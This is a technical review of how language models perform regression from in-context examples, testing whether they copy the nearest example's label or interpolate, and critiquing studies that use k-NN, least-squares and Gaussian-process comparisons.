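The two main studies seem to disagree about whether errors grow with the number of inputs to a function. Akata and colleagues tested functions with up to four inputs and found no noticeable difference in error as the number increased. Lin tested up to 100 inputs and found that errors rose steeply.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the noise. With Akata and colleagues' stated variances, a perfect predictor has an error of 0.025, and always answering 0 gives 0.036. A sensible method can't do much worse than 0.036, even on a hard function with four inputs, so the methods' errors can differ only slightly. In most of Lin's tests, the noise is small. On linear functions, a perfect predictor has an RMSE of 0.1, while predicting the mean of the labels gives about 1.

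When Lin gave the models about four examples per input, RMSE on linear functions rose from about 0.2 with one input to about 1.0 with 20, and then stayed there. From 20 inputs on, all four Qwen3 models scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 on these functions, so model size no longer made much difference. On small neural networks, RMSE exceeded 5 with 40 inputs. Part of that increase is presumably due to larger labels, since Lin scales the weights of the linear and quadratic functions but lists no such scaling for the networks.

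Lin concludes that beyond about 20 inputs the models effectively ignore the input and give a constant answer. The errors are compatible with this, but they are also compatible with copying, as a short calculation shows. On a linear function, a copier's miss is the effect of the gap between the query and the nearest example, plus the noise in two labels. If the weights point in a random direction and their squares sum to 1, the copier's mean squared error is

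D²/d + 2σ²

where D² is the average squared distance to the nearest example, d is the number of inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Lin draws each input from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 inputs and 80 examples, D² is then about 18, and the copier's RMSE comes to about 0.97. The mean of the labels would score 1.01. The two rules are almost level, so an RMSE near 1.0 can't show which of them a model resembles. Least squares would score about 0.12 on the same prompts, which means that the models missed nearly everything the examples could have told them.

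On linear functions with eight to ten inputs, the RMSE of Lin's models levelled off between 0.9 and 1.1. By the same calculation, copying the nearest of 100 examples would give an RMSE of about 0.8 with ten inputs, so the models did worse than copying here.

Lin also measured what happens when some of the inputs are irrelevant. In this test the output is the sum of the relevant features plus a little noise, so every relevant weight is 1. The other features are random numbers with no effect on the output, and each prompt holds 20 examples. Lin doesn't name the language model, though the preceding tests use Nemotron-120B. The table gives RMSE:

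| Relevant features | Features shown | Language model | 1-NN | 5-NN | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.293 | 0.403 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.121 | 0.666 | 0.658 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.110 | 0.623 | 0.729 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.702 | 1.033 | 0.976 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.131 | 0.976 | 1.003 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.933 | 1.398 | 1.250 | 0.123 |

The language model has a lower error than both neighbour rules in every row. Adding three irrelevant features to two relevant ones multiplies its error by 6.4, compared with 1.3 for 5-NN. Lin stresses this faster growth, but the factor is large because the model's error was close to zero to begin with. Even with the irrelevant features, its error is 0.702, well below the 0.976 for 5-NN.

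These are the clearest figures available comparing a language model with a 1-NN rule, but the choice of weights makes the task easier than ordinary regression. With one relevant feature, the output equals that feature. With two or three, it is their sum, and language models are good at addition. Results were much worse with random weights. Nemotron-120B had an RMSE of 0.82 when given five inputs and 50 examples.

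Lin attributes the pattern to the model projecting the data onto a single direction, which fails when more than one feature matters. But every linear function varies along a single direction, including the sum of two features, so this can't explain why two relevant features are harder than one. A simpler guess is that the model has trouble identifying which numbers to add among irrelevant ones.

### How noise changes the comparison

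Lin tested Nemotron-120B with five inputs at four noise levels. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the model's RMSE on linear functions fell from 1.19 with three examples to 0.82 with 50. With a standard deviation of 1, it fell from 1.69 to 1.33. According to Lin, the model consistently beat 1-NN at the lowest noise level with ten or more examples, but barely matched 1-NN at the highest.

Other figures in the thesis suggest the opposite, at least for 50 examples. In the table's five-feature row, the copier's RMSE with 20 examples is 1.033, but the squared weights in that row sum to 2. Rescaling the weights so that their squares sum to 1 gives a squared error of (1.033² − 0.02)/2 + 0.02 = 0.54, or an RMSE of 0.74. With 50 examples, the nearest one is closer, and a copier should have an RMSE of about 0.63. Nemotron's RMSE of 0.82 is worse than both 0.74 and 0.63.

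At the highest noise level, noise with a variance of 1 enters a copier's error twice, once through the copied label and once through the target. Its RMSE therefore cannot be expected to fall below √2, or 1.41, however close the nearest example is. Nemotron scored 1.33. Unless the noise test used differently scaled weights, the model did worse than copying when the labels were accurate and better when they were noisy.

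That would make sense if the model crudely averages several labels. Averaging reduces noise but also blurs the function, so it helps only when the labels are noisy. The mean of all 50 labels, which ignores the query, would have an error of about 1.43 at the highest noise level, so Nemotron was extracting only a little information from the inputs.

The same consideration applies to the Qwen-3 results. In the tests by Akata and colleagues, the stated noise variance equals the variance of the functions. This is the same ratio as in Lin's noisiest condition, where a copier is easiest to beat. Vacareanu and colleagues used noise-free functions, which are a more demanding test.

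Lin trained a small transformer from scratch on noisy linear functions. Given 50 examples at the lowest noise level, it reached an RMSE of about 0.15, compared with 0.82 for Nemotron. The transformer architecture can therefore do regression much more accurately than Nemotron did from a text prompt.

### Stronger neighbour rules

In an appendix, Vacareanu and colleagues asked whether language models are just a better k-NN. They first compared the models with three k-NN variants. On all four linear datasets, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 beat every variant. On the non-linear datasets, at least one k-NN variant beat Claude 3 Opus in only two cases, both using data generated by a neural network with random weights.

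The margins on linear data could be large. In one dataset, only one of the three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of ordinary linear regression. GPT-4 had 2.26, and a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, had 5.32. An error of 0.14 is very hard to explain by any kind of neighbour averaging, because the two irrelevant inputs distort the distances it relies on.

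They then widened the comparison to 70 k-NN variants, which used between one and 11 neighbours, weighted them equally or by distance, and measured distance in five ways. The plotted results include the best variant for each dataset, an advantage the language models did not have. Even so, the nine best methods were all language models on every dataset except one. Several were open models, such as DBRX and Mixtral.

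The exception was Friedman #1, a standard test function with five relevant inputs, on which only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat the k-NN variants. Vacareanu and colleagues say that these two models beat every variant on every dataset. The second comparison presumably left out the two neural-network datasets, since Claude 3 Opus had lost to k-NN on both in the first.

Input scaling may explain part of the exception. All the inputs of Friedman #1 run from 0 to 1, so a k-NN method can use them without rescaling. The inputs of Friedman #2 and #3 have very different ranges, and none of the 70 variants rescales them. But unequal ranges can't explain the rest of the results, because the language models also won on the linear datasets, whose inputs all have the same scale, and on the wavy function, which has only one input.

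This is better evidence than a win over the 1-NN rule alone, because the 70 variants include distance-weighted averages, whose answers change gradually between examples, much like a kernel smoother's. A language model that beats them is probably using more than the labels of a few close examples. However, the appendix gives the results as ranks, which don't show how much the models won by, and the models are now old.

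In all these tests, the language model and the k-NN rule get the same prompt, but the rule is designed to use the close examples, while the model must find them in a long list. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. For each query, a retrieval program picked up to 128 similar rows from a table, giving more weight to features that predict the label well. The language model received these rows as examples, and the k-NN baseline averaged their labels.

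Wen and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 after training it further on 319 other tables, so the results are weak evidence about general-purpose models. On 40 regression datasets, the model had a lower error than the k-NN average on 28, a higher error on eight, and the same error to three decimals on four. Where its error was higher, the difference was at most about 10%, but some of its improvements over k-NN were large. On one telecommunications dataset, its error was 0.190 as a fraction of the average label, compared with 0.797 for k-NN.

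The nearest-neighbour baseline is an average, and a pure copier might have done better. On a soil dataset with whole-number labels, the language model's error was 0.000 and the average's was 0.031. Copying the right row gives an exact answer, while an average of whole numbers usually isn't a whole number. On a wine-quality dataset, where the labels are whole numbers from 3 to 9, the model beat every other method in the table, including ones tuned to that dataset. Both wins could come from copying, but Wen and colleagues didn't include a 1-NN rule, which would have shown whether they did.

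The Phi-3 model's accuracy depended heavily on which rows it received as examples. Given random rows instead of similar ones, it beat the neighbour average on only six of the 40 datasets. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, restricting the examples to the same year and the same kind of day (working or not) cut its error from 0.375 to 0.152. A model that could estimate one accurate function from any large set of rows would depend less on having close neighbours in the prompt.

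### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the leading models of 2026 with a 1-NN rule on regression tasks. The closest study, *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific tables with 4 to 30 features. Its main results compare these models with random forests, XGBoost and TabPFN (a neural network built for tables), but not with a k-NN rule.

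Their results suggest that Lin's findings for many inputs may not hold for stronger models. With 100 examples and real variable names, the five models had a median R² of 0.865, slightly above the 0.846 for the three comparison methods. Removing the feature and target names lowered the models' median by only about 0.04, so most of their accuracy came from the numbers. Lin's models explained almost none of the variation in random linear functions with 20 inputs.

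However, the two tests differ in more than their models. Features in real tables are often related, which makes close matches easier to find, so a neighbour rule might also do well on them. On many of Wen and colleagues' tables, the k-NN average was within a few percent of the language model. The main results for the 20 scientific tables include no 1-NN score, so they don't show how close copying the nearest example would have come to the R² of 0.865.

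Ma and colleagues also found that letting the models reason at length before answering, with five examples in the prompt, did not substantially improve accuracy. If that holds for plain number pairs, requiring a direct answer may lower newer models' scores less than their weakness at unaided arithmetic would suggest.

Two other studies from 2026 compare language models with distance-based methods, but on classification. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) has the right design for comparing error because four open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models and a distance-weighted k-NN rule all use the same eight retrieved examples. But classification can't separate copying from interpolation. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude's answers on 20 two-dimensional problems with those of many standard classifiers. The closest match was a GP classifier with a fairly smooth Matérn kernel, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of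 the points, and the next four were also GPs. This comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it can distinguish methods with the same total error.

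## Tests that look at single answers

An average error measures how far a model's answers are from the true values, and different rules can produce the same error. If the true value at query 18 were 120, a model that copied the nearest label would answer 140 and a model that copied the label at input 10 would answer 100, an error of 20 in both cases.

Averaging errors over many functions also hides mixtures of strategies. On the smoothest kernel with 49 examples, the copier's error is 0.036 and the best possible is 0.026. A model with an error of 0.031, halfway between them, might average the labels moderately well every time, or it might copy on half the functions and predict as well as possible on the rest. Akata and colleagues take errors well below the 1-NN baseline as a sign that models do not simply recall earlier parts of the prompt. Such errors show that a model doesn't always copy,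 but it could still copy often.

To identify the rule, a tester has to compare the model's answers with those each rule would produce, preferably on prompts where the rules produce different answers.

### Sliding the query

The simplest test keeps the examples at inputs 0, 10 and 20 fixed and moves only the query, from 10 to 20 in small increments. A 1-NN copier's answers jump from 100 to 140 at the midpoint, while linear interpolation between the two neighbours rises steadily from 100 to 140. A least-squares line rises slightly less steeply and passes through neither label, and the 2-NN average stays constant.

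If there is a step, its position shows which distance the copier uses. A copier that compares ratios switches at about 14.1 instead of 15. A copier that uses edit distance answers 100 for whole-number queries up through 19.

Each query needs its own prompt. If the queries shared one prompt in rising order, the model could continue its own series of answers and produce a ramp that depends little on the examples. The gaps between queries must also be small. A kernel smoother whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 gives 103 at query 14 and 137 at query 16. With queries two units apart, its answers would look almost exactly like copies of the nearest example's answer.

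A step can also come from how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) varied a single number in a prompt and measured how sharply the output changed. For a prompt about the order of whole numbers, a Mistral model's output changed abruptly around 42, as it should have. But all the Pythia models tested also showed a jump between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is their tokenizer, which starts splitting numbers into two tokens at 2021. To check, a tester can move the examples and repeat the slide. A step caused by the tokenizer will stay at the same number instead of moving with the midpoint between the examples, as a copier's step would.

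Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested models on a two-dimensional task with two classes, keeping the examples fixed and asking for the class at each point of a 50 × 50 grid. The models, including GPT-4o, produced irregular, patchy regions even when a straight line separated the classes, and even where accuracy was high. Copying the nearest example can also produce a ragged boundary, but each connected patch would then contain at least one example of its class, so patches with no example inside would be evidence against copying.

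The patches also changed with details that should not matter. Shuffling the same 32 examples gave Llama-3-8B a different boundary each time, and renaming the classes flipped some predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed its answers where it was least certain. A single slide can therefore mislead, and a tester should repeat it with the examples in several random orders. Newer models may be more regular. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely with a GP classifier on 20 × 20 grids, so its predictions can't have contained many stray patches.

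### Sampling many answers

At temperature 0, a gradual change in a model's probabilities can appear as a sudden change in its answer. Huang and Liu (2026) showed this in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, using a task with no examples. They asked the small model Qwen3-4B to pick a number between 1 and 30, and slightly altered the activity of one neuron before it answered. On one prompt, this changed the answer from 17 to 15. On another, it shifted the probabilities, but the answer remained 17.

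Sampling shows such shifts, but the tester has to look at the whole set of answers, because their mean can make copying look like interpolation. With the examples (10, 100) and (20, 140) and the query 12, a model might copy 100 in 80% of samples and 140 in the rest. Its mean answer would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108, which is the interpolated value, even though it never gives an answer between the two labels.

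The median of the same answers is 100, as the 1-NN rule predicts. If the query moves from 10 to 20 and the share of 140s rises steadily from none to all, the mean rises in a straight line, while the median changes in a single step at the midpoint. The same model could therefore look like an interpolator or a nearest-neighbour copier, depending on whether the tester reports the mean or the median.

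Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to obtain the full distribution in *LLM Processes*. One is to run the same prompt many times and discard any output that isn't a number. They usually took 50 samples per query, which is enough to reveal the mixture above, since about ten of the answers would be 140, but is less reliable for rare behaviour. If a model copies a certain label 5% of the time, a set of 50 samples has about an 8% chance of including no copies of it.

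The other way needs access to the model's token probabilities, which open models provide. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the probability of the answer 100 is a product of four terms:

p(1) × p(0 after 1) × p(0 after 10) × p(end after 100)

Without the last term, the product would also include the probabilities of 1000, 1005 and every other number that begins with 100. Requeima and colleagues therefore put an end marker after each value in the prompt. They compared the results of this method with histograms of 1,000 samples per query, and the two looked alike. The method is also useful for testing copying because it gives the exact probability of repeating each label, with no sampling error.

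Two peaks in the distribution can be a correct prediction rather than a sign of copying. Requeima and colleagues generated examples from a process that randomly adds a jump to the output or leaves it out. Given 100 of these examples, Llama-3-70B produced a distribution with two peaks, which is the right prediction for such data. Peaks at the two neighbouring labels therefore suggest copying only if the function has a single value at each input and the labels contain little noise.

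Sampling settings can also hide a mixture. If one token decides between 100 and 140, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of 100s from 80% to 94% and lowers the mean from 108 to 102.4. Top-p, another common setting, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability, so a top-p of 0.7 would remove the 140s. Requeima and colleagues found that neither setting had much effect on the average error of the median answer. The median of this mixture is also unaffected, staying at 100 under all these settings.

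Their usual prompt lists the examples from the farthest to the nearest, which makes it less suitable for a copying test. The nearest example is always the last one, so the test can't distinguish a 1-NN copier from a model that repeats the last label. This order does greatly improve accuracy. On a quadratic function with 20 examples, Llama-2-7B's mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.063 in this order, compared with 0.146 in random order. On the wavy function that Vacareanu and colleagues invented, combining this order with the median of many samples gave an average error of 0.836, compared with 3.137 for their method with the same model.

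Temperature 0 can also hide copying when a model writes digit by digit. Suppose the nearest label is 98 and the model gives it a probability of 40%, spreading the other 60% over the numbers from 100 to 109. The most probable answer is 98, but the most probable first digit is 1, so the model never writes 98 at temperature 0.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found signs that the temperature-0 answer is partly a by-product of this process. They trained small networks to predict Llama-2-7B's next number in a time series from its internal state before it wrote any digits. For series between −1 and 1, the networks' mean squared error was 0.006 when predicting the mean or median of the model's answers, but 0.015 when predicting its temperature-0 answer. The same approach recovers seven quantiles (values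 below which given shares of the answers fall) with much less computation than sampling. However, seven quantiles cannot distinguish a second peak at 140 from a long tail that reaches 140, so a copying test still needs the full distribution.

### Counting exact copies

The copy rate is the share of answers that exactly repeat a label from the prompt. It means little unless compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends mainly on rounding. The table below gives the probability that a number drawn at random from the same distribution as the labels matches one of them in a prompt with 49 examples. It uses the variances that Akata and colleagues state for their labels.

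| Decimals in labels and answers | Matches any of the 49 labels | Matches the nearest example's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 6% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.06% |

With two decimals, a copy rate of 90% would not be evidence of copying. Counting only matches with the nearest example's label makes chance matches much less common, but it does not detect copying from other examples.

These figures assume that a model that does not copy produces numbers in the same proportions as the labels, which may not be true. When Huang and Liu had models choose a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B put 79% of its probability for valid answers on 17, and Qwen3-8B split nearly all of its probability between 15 and 17. An even spread would give each number about 3%. Examples in a prompt probably weaken such preferences, but if a label happens to be a favoured number, the model could still match it without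 copying.

A tester can estimate chance better by counting how often the model's answers match the labels of a different prompt, whose function comes from the same kernel. Numbers the model gives often then raise this count as well as the count of matches with its own prompt. This control still underestimates chance for an interpolator, because its answers lie close to the labels in its own prompt and rounding turns some of them into exact matches. The tester can correct for this by also counting near misses. If the nearest label is 0.043, an interpolator should answer 0.042 or 0.044 about as often as 0.043, while a copier's answers should spike only at 0.043.

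Longer labels make accidental matches rarer, since an interpolated answer would hardly ever equal a label like 139.827 by chance. But the extra digits may change the behaviour being tested. When Requeima and colleagues changed the label range from [0, 1] to [−1,000, 1,000], Llama-2-7B's relative error on one function rose from 0.065 to 0.084. They attribute such losses in accuracy to the additional digits and minus signs. A model may also copy 139.827 as 139.8, which an exact comparison would miss.

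A low copy rate doesn't distinguish interpolation from cruder averaging, nor does it show that the model can't copy. When Garnelo and Czarnecki hid the correct class in one column of a table with up to 60 other columns, Claude Opus 4.6 found and copied it almost perfectly at most table widths.

### Changing one label

Another test measures how much each label contributes to the answer. The tester raises one label by a fixed amount, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and records how far the answer moves. For the three examples and query 18, raising one label by 10 has these effects:

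| Rule | Label at input 0 | Label at input 10 | Label at input 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (1-NN) | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Inverse-square weights | +0.1 | +0.6 | +9.3 |
| 2-NN average | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Line between the two neighbours | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Least-squares line | −0.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
| Mean of all labels | +3.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 |

Changing only the nearest label distinguishes these rules poorly, because four of them move the answer by 7 to 10. Changing the other labels distinguishes them better. Only the least-squares line gives a lower answer when the label at input 0 goes up, because raising the line's left end tilts its right end down.

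Each row adds up to 10, apart from rounding, because raising every label by 10 raises each rule's answer by 10. If a model's effects add up to much less, something other than the labels must be limiting how far its answer moves. That could be prior knowledge about plausible outputs, or a pull towards zero, as in a GP with a zero-mean prior.

This test can also fail when a model copies one neighbour in some answers and the other neighbour in the rest. If the label at 20 rises by 10, the linearly interpolated answer at query 12 rises by 2. The average answer of a model that copies that label one time in five also rises by 2, since a fifth of its answers go from 140 to 150 and the rest stay at 100. Because the average shifts are the same, only the individual answers can distinguish this model from one that interpolates.

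An effect of that size is also hard to measure by sampling. The mixture's answers have a standard deviation of 16, so the difference between two means of 50 samples has a standard error of 3.2, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 2,000 samples per prompt. At temperature 0 there is no sampling error, but a small change in a label may shift the probabilities without changing the answer. A large change, such as a label of 240 among 70 and 100, breaks the trend, and the model may treat that label as an outlier. Testing several sizes of change shows whether the answer moves in proportion to the change, as it does under every rule in the table.

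Lin ran this test on Nemotron-120B at temperature 0, with noisy linear functions. For each prompt, Lin changed every label in turn and recorded the effects. Lin then calculated how strongly the pattern of effects correlated with the patterns that three rules would produce:

| Inputs | Examples | Least squares | 1-NN | 5-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
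| 10 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Lin reads the first row as a sign of some global regression, but the evidence for that is weak. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the effects, and least squares has only a small lead over 1-NN. The two rules can also produce similar patterns. In the worked example with three labels, their patterns have a correlation of 0.87, so a model that followed one rule exactly would appear to follow the other fairly well. From five inputs on, 1-NN fits slightly better than least squares, but with ten inputs neither describes the model.

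### Comparing answers with each rule

An agreement test compares the model's answers with those of each candidate rule on the same prompts. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* did this for a small transformer, using two measures. The first is the squared difference between answers. The second, suited to linear functions, fits a linear function through the model's answers to many queries with the same examples and compares its slope with each rule's. In the sliding test, the slope is 4 for the line between the neighbours, 3.5 for least squares, and 6 for a line fitted through the copier's staircase between 10 and 20.

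This comparison is most informative where the candidate rules disagree. With eight inputs and fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit every example exactly. The small trained transformer's predictions in that study still agreed with the function with the smallest weights, which least squares also gives by convention. The best queries for testing copying lie close to the midpoint between two examples. At 14.9, the 1-NN rule gives 100 and the line between the neighbours gives 119.6.

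Lin compared Nemotron-120B's answers on 200 prompts with k-NN averages (k from 1 to 5), the mean of the labels, least squares, and ridge regression, which is least squares with the weights pulled towards zero. On linear functions with one or two inputs, the answers had a correlation above 0.95 with both least squares and ridge regression. With three to five inputs, ridge regression with strong shrinkage and averages of three to five neighbours matched best, but R² was below 0.35. With ten inputs, every correlation was below 0.4 and R² was close to zero. On non-linear functions with five inputs, the answers had a correlation of about 0.75 with averages of three to five neighbours, and a lower one with least squares.

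Any two accurate methods agree with each other because both are close to the truth, so a correlation above 0.95 is not conclusive by itself. In Lin's results, the 1-NN rule has an RMSE of 0.293 with one input and 20 examples, on labels with a variance of about 1. By a rough calculation, a pure copier's answers would then have a correlation of about 0.96 with least squares, or about 0.9 with two inputs. The result for one input therefore can't rule out copying. The result for two inputs counts against it, but only if the number of examples was similar.

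Subtracting the true function from all the answers first would remove the agreement that comes from shared accuracy, so the tester could see whether the model's errors match the copier's. The tester should also report the average difference between answers, because correlation ignores scale. A model that always gave half the least-squares answer would correlate perfectly with it.

The method that best matches a model's answers may still match them poorly. On the two-input problems that Garnelo and Czarnecki used, nearest-neighbour classifiers with few neighbours agreed with Claude almost as often as the GPs did, and the difference was too small to choose between them. With more inputs, none of 252 versions of standard classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of its predictions. To test whether Claude was following one of these methods but making random mistakes, they added noise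 that could grow with the number of inputs. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

A GP predicts a range of plausible values as well as a best guess, which allows another kind of comparison. Akata and colleagues calculated how likely each of the models' answers was under different kernels. However, rough kernels predict wide ranges, which penalise large misses less. If one kernel predicts with a standard deviation of 0.03 and another with 0.3, an answer 0.1 from the centre of both is about 24 times as likely under the second.

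Akata and colleagues scored answers from Gaussian processes (GPs) whose kernels they knew. They found that when GPs with the smooth squared exponential kernel predicted functions drawn from that kernel, their answers were more likely under the jagged Matérn ½ kernel than under their own. It would be worth checking every test described here in the same way before applying it to a language model, by running it on answers from a known rule to see whether it identifies that rule.

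### Why Lin's two results differ

With two inputs, Nemotron gives almost the same answers as least squares, but the effects of changing its labels only weakly resemble the least-squares pattern. Both findings can be true because different ways of weighting the labels can lead to the same answer.

In the worked example, changing the label at 10 from 100 to 105 puts the three examples exactly on a line. At query 18, the line between the neighbours and the least-squares line then both give 133. But raising the label at 10 by a further 10 moves the first answer by 2 and the second by 3.3, and only the least-squares answer depends on the label at 0.

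Lin's label-change test with two inputs leaves even more freedom in the weights. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of the six labels. For the answer to be exactly right on every noise-free linear function, the weighted sum of the examples' values for each input only needs to equal the query's value for that input. These two conditions leave four directions in which the weights can vary without changing the answer. The noise in Lin's labels has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so many different weightings would agree closely with least squares. For instance, a model could work out the function from two well-chosen examples and ignore the other four.

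Poor measurement could also explain the gap. With six examples, each pattern has only six values, so its correlation with any rule is unstable. At temperature 0, some labels may appear to have no effect because the change to them was too small to alter the answer. If the comparison of answers used more than six examples, least squares and the model would both have been more accurate, so they would have agreed more.

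The agreement in answers is therefore reasonable evidence that Nemotron's output is close to a linear function of two inputs, but it doesn't show that the model computes that output by least squares. Noisier labels would make the comparison more demanding, because the gap between the answers of two rules that weight the labels differently grows in proportion to the noise. Raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 would typically make that gap ten times as large. Running both tests on the same noisy prompts, with several sizes of label change, would show whether the weak correlations come from the model or from the measurement.

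## The shape of the curve between examples, and how training changes it

The examples alone don't determine what a model that doesn't copy should predict between them, since a straight line, a gentle bend and a jagged path can all pass through the same labels. Each Gaussian process (GP) kernel encodes a specific assumption about the curve's shape between examples and implies one best curve, so researchers have tried to find the kernel that best fits a model's answers.

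### Rough and smooth kernels

A GP's prediction for a query x* is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ y

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ k*

Here y is the vector of labels with their mean subtracted, K is the matrix of covariances between the function's values at the examples, and k* is the vector of covariances between its value at the query and its value at each example. σ_ε² I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the labels. An example gets more weight if its value is strongly related to the value at the query, and less if another example already supplies the same information. The variance depends on where the examples lie but not on their labels.

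The squared exponential kernel gives function values at inputs a distance d apart a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), while the Matérn ½ kernel gives them a correlation of exp(−d/ℓ). The resulting functions differ most over short distances. With a function variance of 1 and a length scale ℓ of 8, a squared exponential function typically changes by 0.0125 over a step of 0.1 and by 0.000125 over a step of 0.001, so its slope is about 0.125 in both cases. A Matérn ½ function typically changes by about 0.16 over a step of 0.1 and 0.016 over a step of 0.001, so its apparent slope rises from 1.6 to 16. The function has no definite slope anywhere because this apparent slope keeps rising as the step shrinks.

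For one input and no noise, the Matérn ½ prediction between two adjacent examples depends only on those two. The reason is that its correlations multiply along the line: the correlation between inputs 0 and 18 equals the correlation between 0 and 10 times the correlation between 10 and 18. Once the value at 10 is known, the value at 0 adds nothing. If the neighbours lie at a and b, their weights at a query x are

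sinh((b − x)/ℓ) / sinh((b − a)/ℓ) for the left one, and sinh((x − a)/ℓ) / sinh((b − a)/ℓ) for the right one.

The function sinh(u), the hyperbolic sine, is almost equal to u when u is small. When the neighbours are close together compared with the length scale, the weights are therefore nearly those of a straight line. The three examples from the first section show this at query 18:

| Rule | Weight of label at 0 | At 10 | At 20 | Prediction |
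|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 8 | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 136.4 |
| Matérn ½, ℓ = 8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 129.7 |
| Matérn ½, ℓ = 100 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 132.0 |
| Line between the two neighbours | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 132.0 |

Functions under the Matérn ½ kernel are jagged, but the prediction between examples is smooth because it averages over all the jagged paths that pass through the labels. A model that treats functions as rough is therefore interpolating between neighbours rather than copying the nearest one. The squared exponential kernel also uses the label at 0, which gives information about how the curve bends.

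When labels are noisy, the two neighbouring examples no longer determine the function's value at their own inputs, so even the Matérn ½ prediction depends on examples farther away.

### Scoring a model's answers under each kernel

Akata and colleagues borrowed a method from cognitive science to infer which kernel a language model's answers resemble. For each prompt, they gave the examples to a GP and computed its predictive distribution at the query. They then calculated the log-likelihood of the model's answer under that distribution. If the answer lies a distance r from the GP's mean and the variance is v, the log-likelihood is

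−½ log(2πv) − r²/(2v)

They averaged this score over all predictions and repeated the calculation with other kernels. The candidates were the squared exponential and three Matérn kernels, with smoothness ν of 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. A larger ν means smoother functions, and the squared exponential is the limit as ν grows. All scoring GPs had a function variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.001.

For functions of one input, answers from all three Qwen-3 models were most likely under the Matérn ½ kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the functions came from the squared exponential kernel. Gemma and Llama models showed the same order. Within the squared exponential family, short length scales scored far better than long ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's average score was −195 at a length scale of 1 and −6,390 at a length scale of 8.

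With more inputs, the order changed. The table gives the average log-likelihood per answer for the 14-billion-parameter model on squared exponential functions, calculated from the published totals for 19,200 predictions:

| Scoring kernel | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn ½ | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| Matérn 1½ | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.83 |
| Matérn 2½ | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.81 |
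| Squared exponential | −398 | −0.36 | −0.74 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that the models expect rough functions when there are few inputs and smooth ones when there are more.

We can probably learn little about the models from the results for three and four inputs. According to the stated variances, nearly all labels lie within 0.13 of zero, while the GPs used for scoring have a prior standard deviation of 1. Any sensible answer is close to the GP's mean on that scale, so r²/(2v) is almost zero and the score depends mainly on v. The kernel with the narrowest prediction therefore scores best, whatever the model answers. A GP that had learned nothing from the examples would give an answer of 0 a score of −0.92, and all the four-input scores are close to that. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model and for Matérn ½ functions are almost the same as well, as one would expect if the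 answers hardly mattered. The prompt is also worded differently for one input than for several, which may affect the results too.

### Why smooth predictions can look rough

With one input, the examples lie close together and the squared exponential kernel makes very narrow predictions. Akata and colleagues point out that this biases the comparison towards rough kernels, which make wider predictions.

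In the worked case, with a function variance of 1, a length scale of 8 and no noise, the standard deviation at query 18 is 0.15 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.61 under Matérn ½. If both predictions had the same mean, an answer exactly on that mean would score 1.4 higher under the squared exponential kernel, the most that kernel could gain. An answer 0.26 away would score the same under both. An answer a full unit away would score about 19 lower under the squared exponential kernel, so a few large misses can outweigh many accurate answers.

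Large misses seem to dominate the published averages. A score of −6,390 implies a root-mean-square miss of about 113 predicted standard deviations. If the predictive variance included the stated noise, that miss would be at least 3.6, on labels that rarely exceed 0.13. Misses that large are hard to reconcile with the model's low average error, unless a few extreme answers dominate the score or the variances used for scoring were smaller than stated.

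The analysis also gave wrong results for answers from GPs with known kernels, and wide variance alone can't explain this. If the answers are random draws from a GP's own predictive distribution, no other distribution can give them a higher average score. If the answers are the means of that distribution, a wider one always gives them a lower score. The GPs that made the predictions must therefore have differed in some setting from the ones that scored them. One possibility is the function variance, which was far too large in the scoring GPs.

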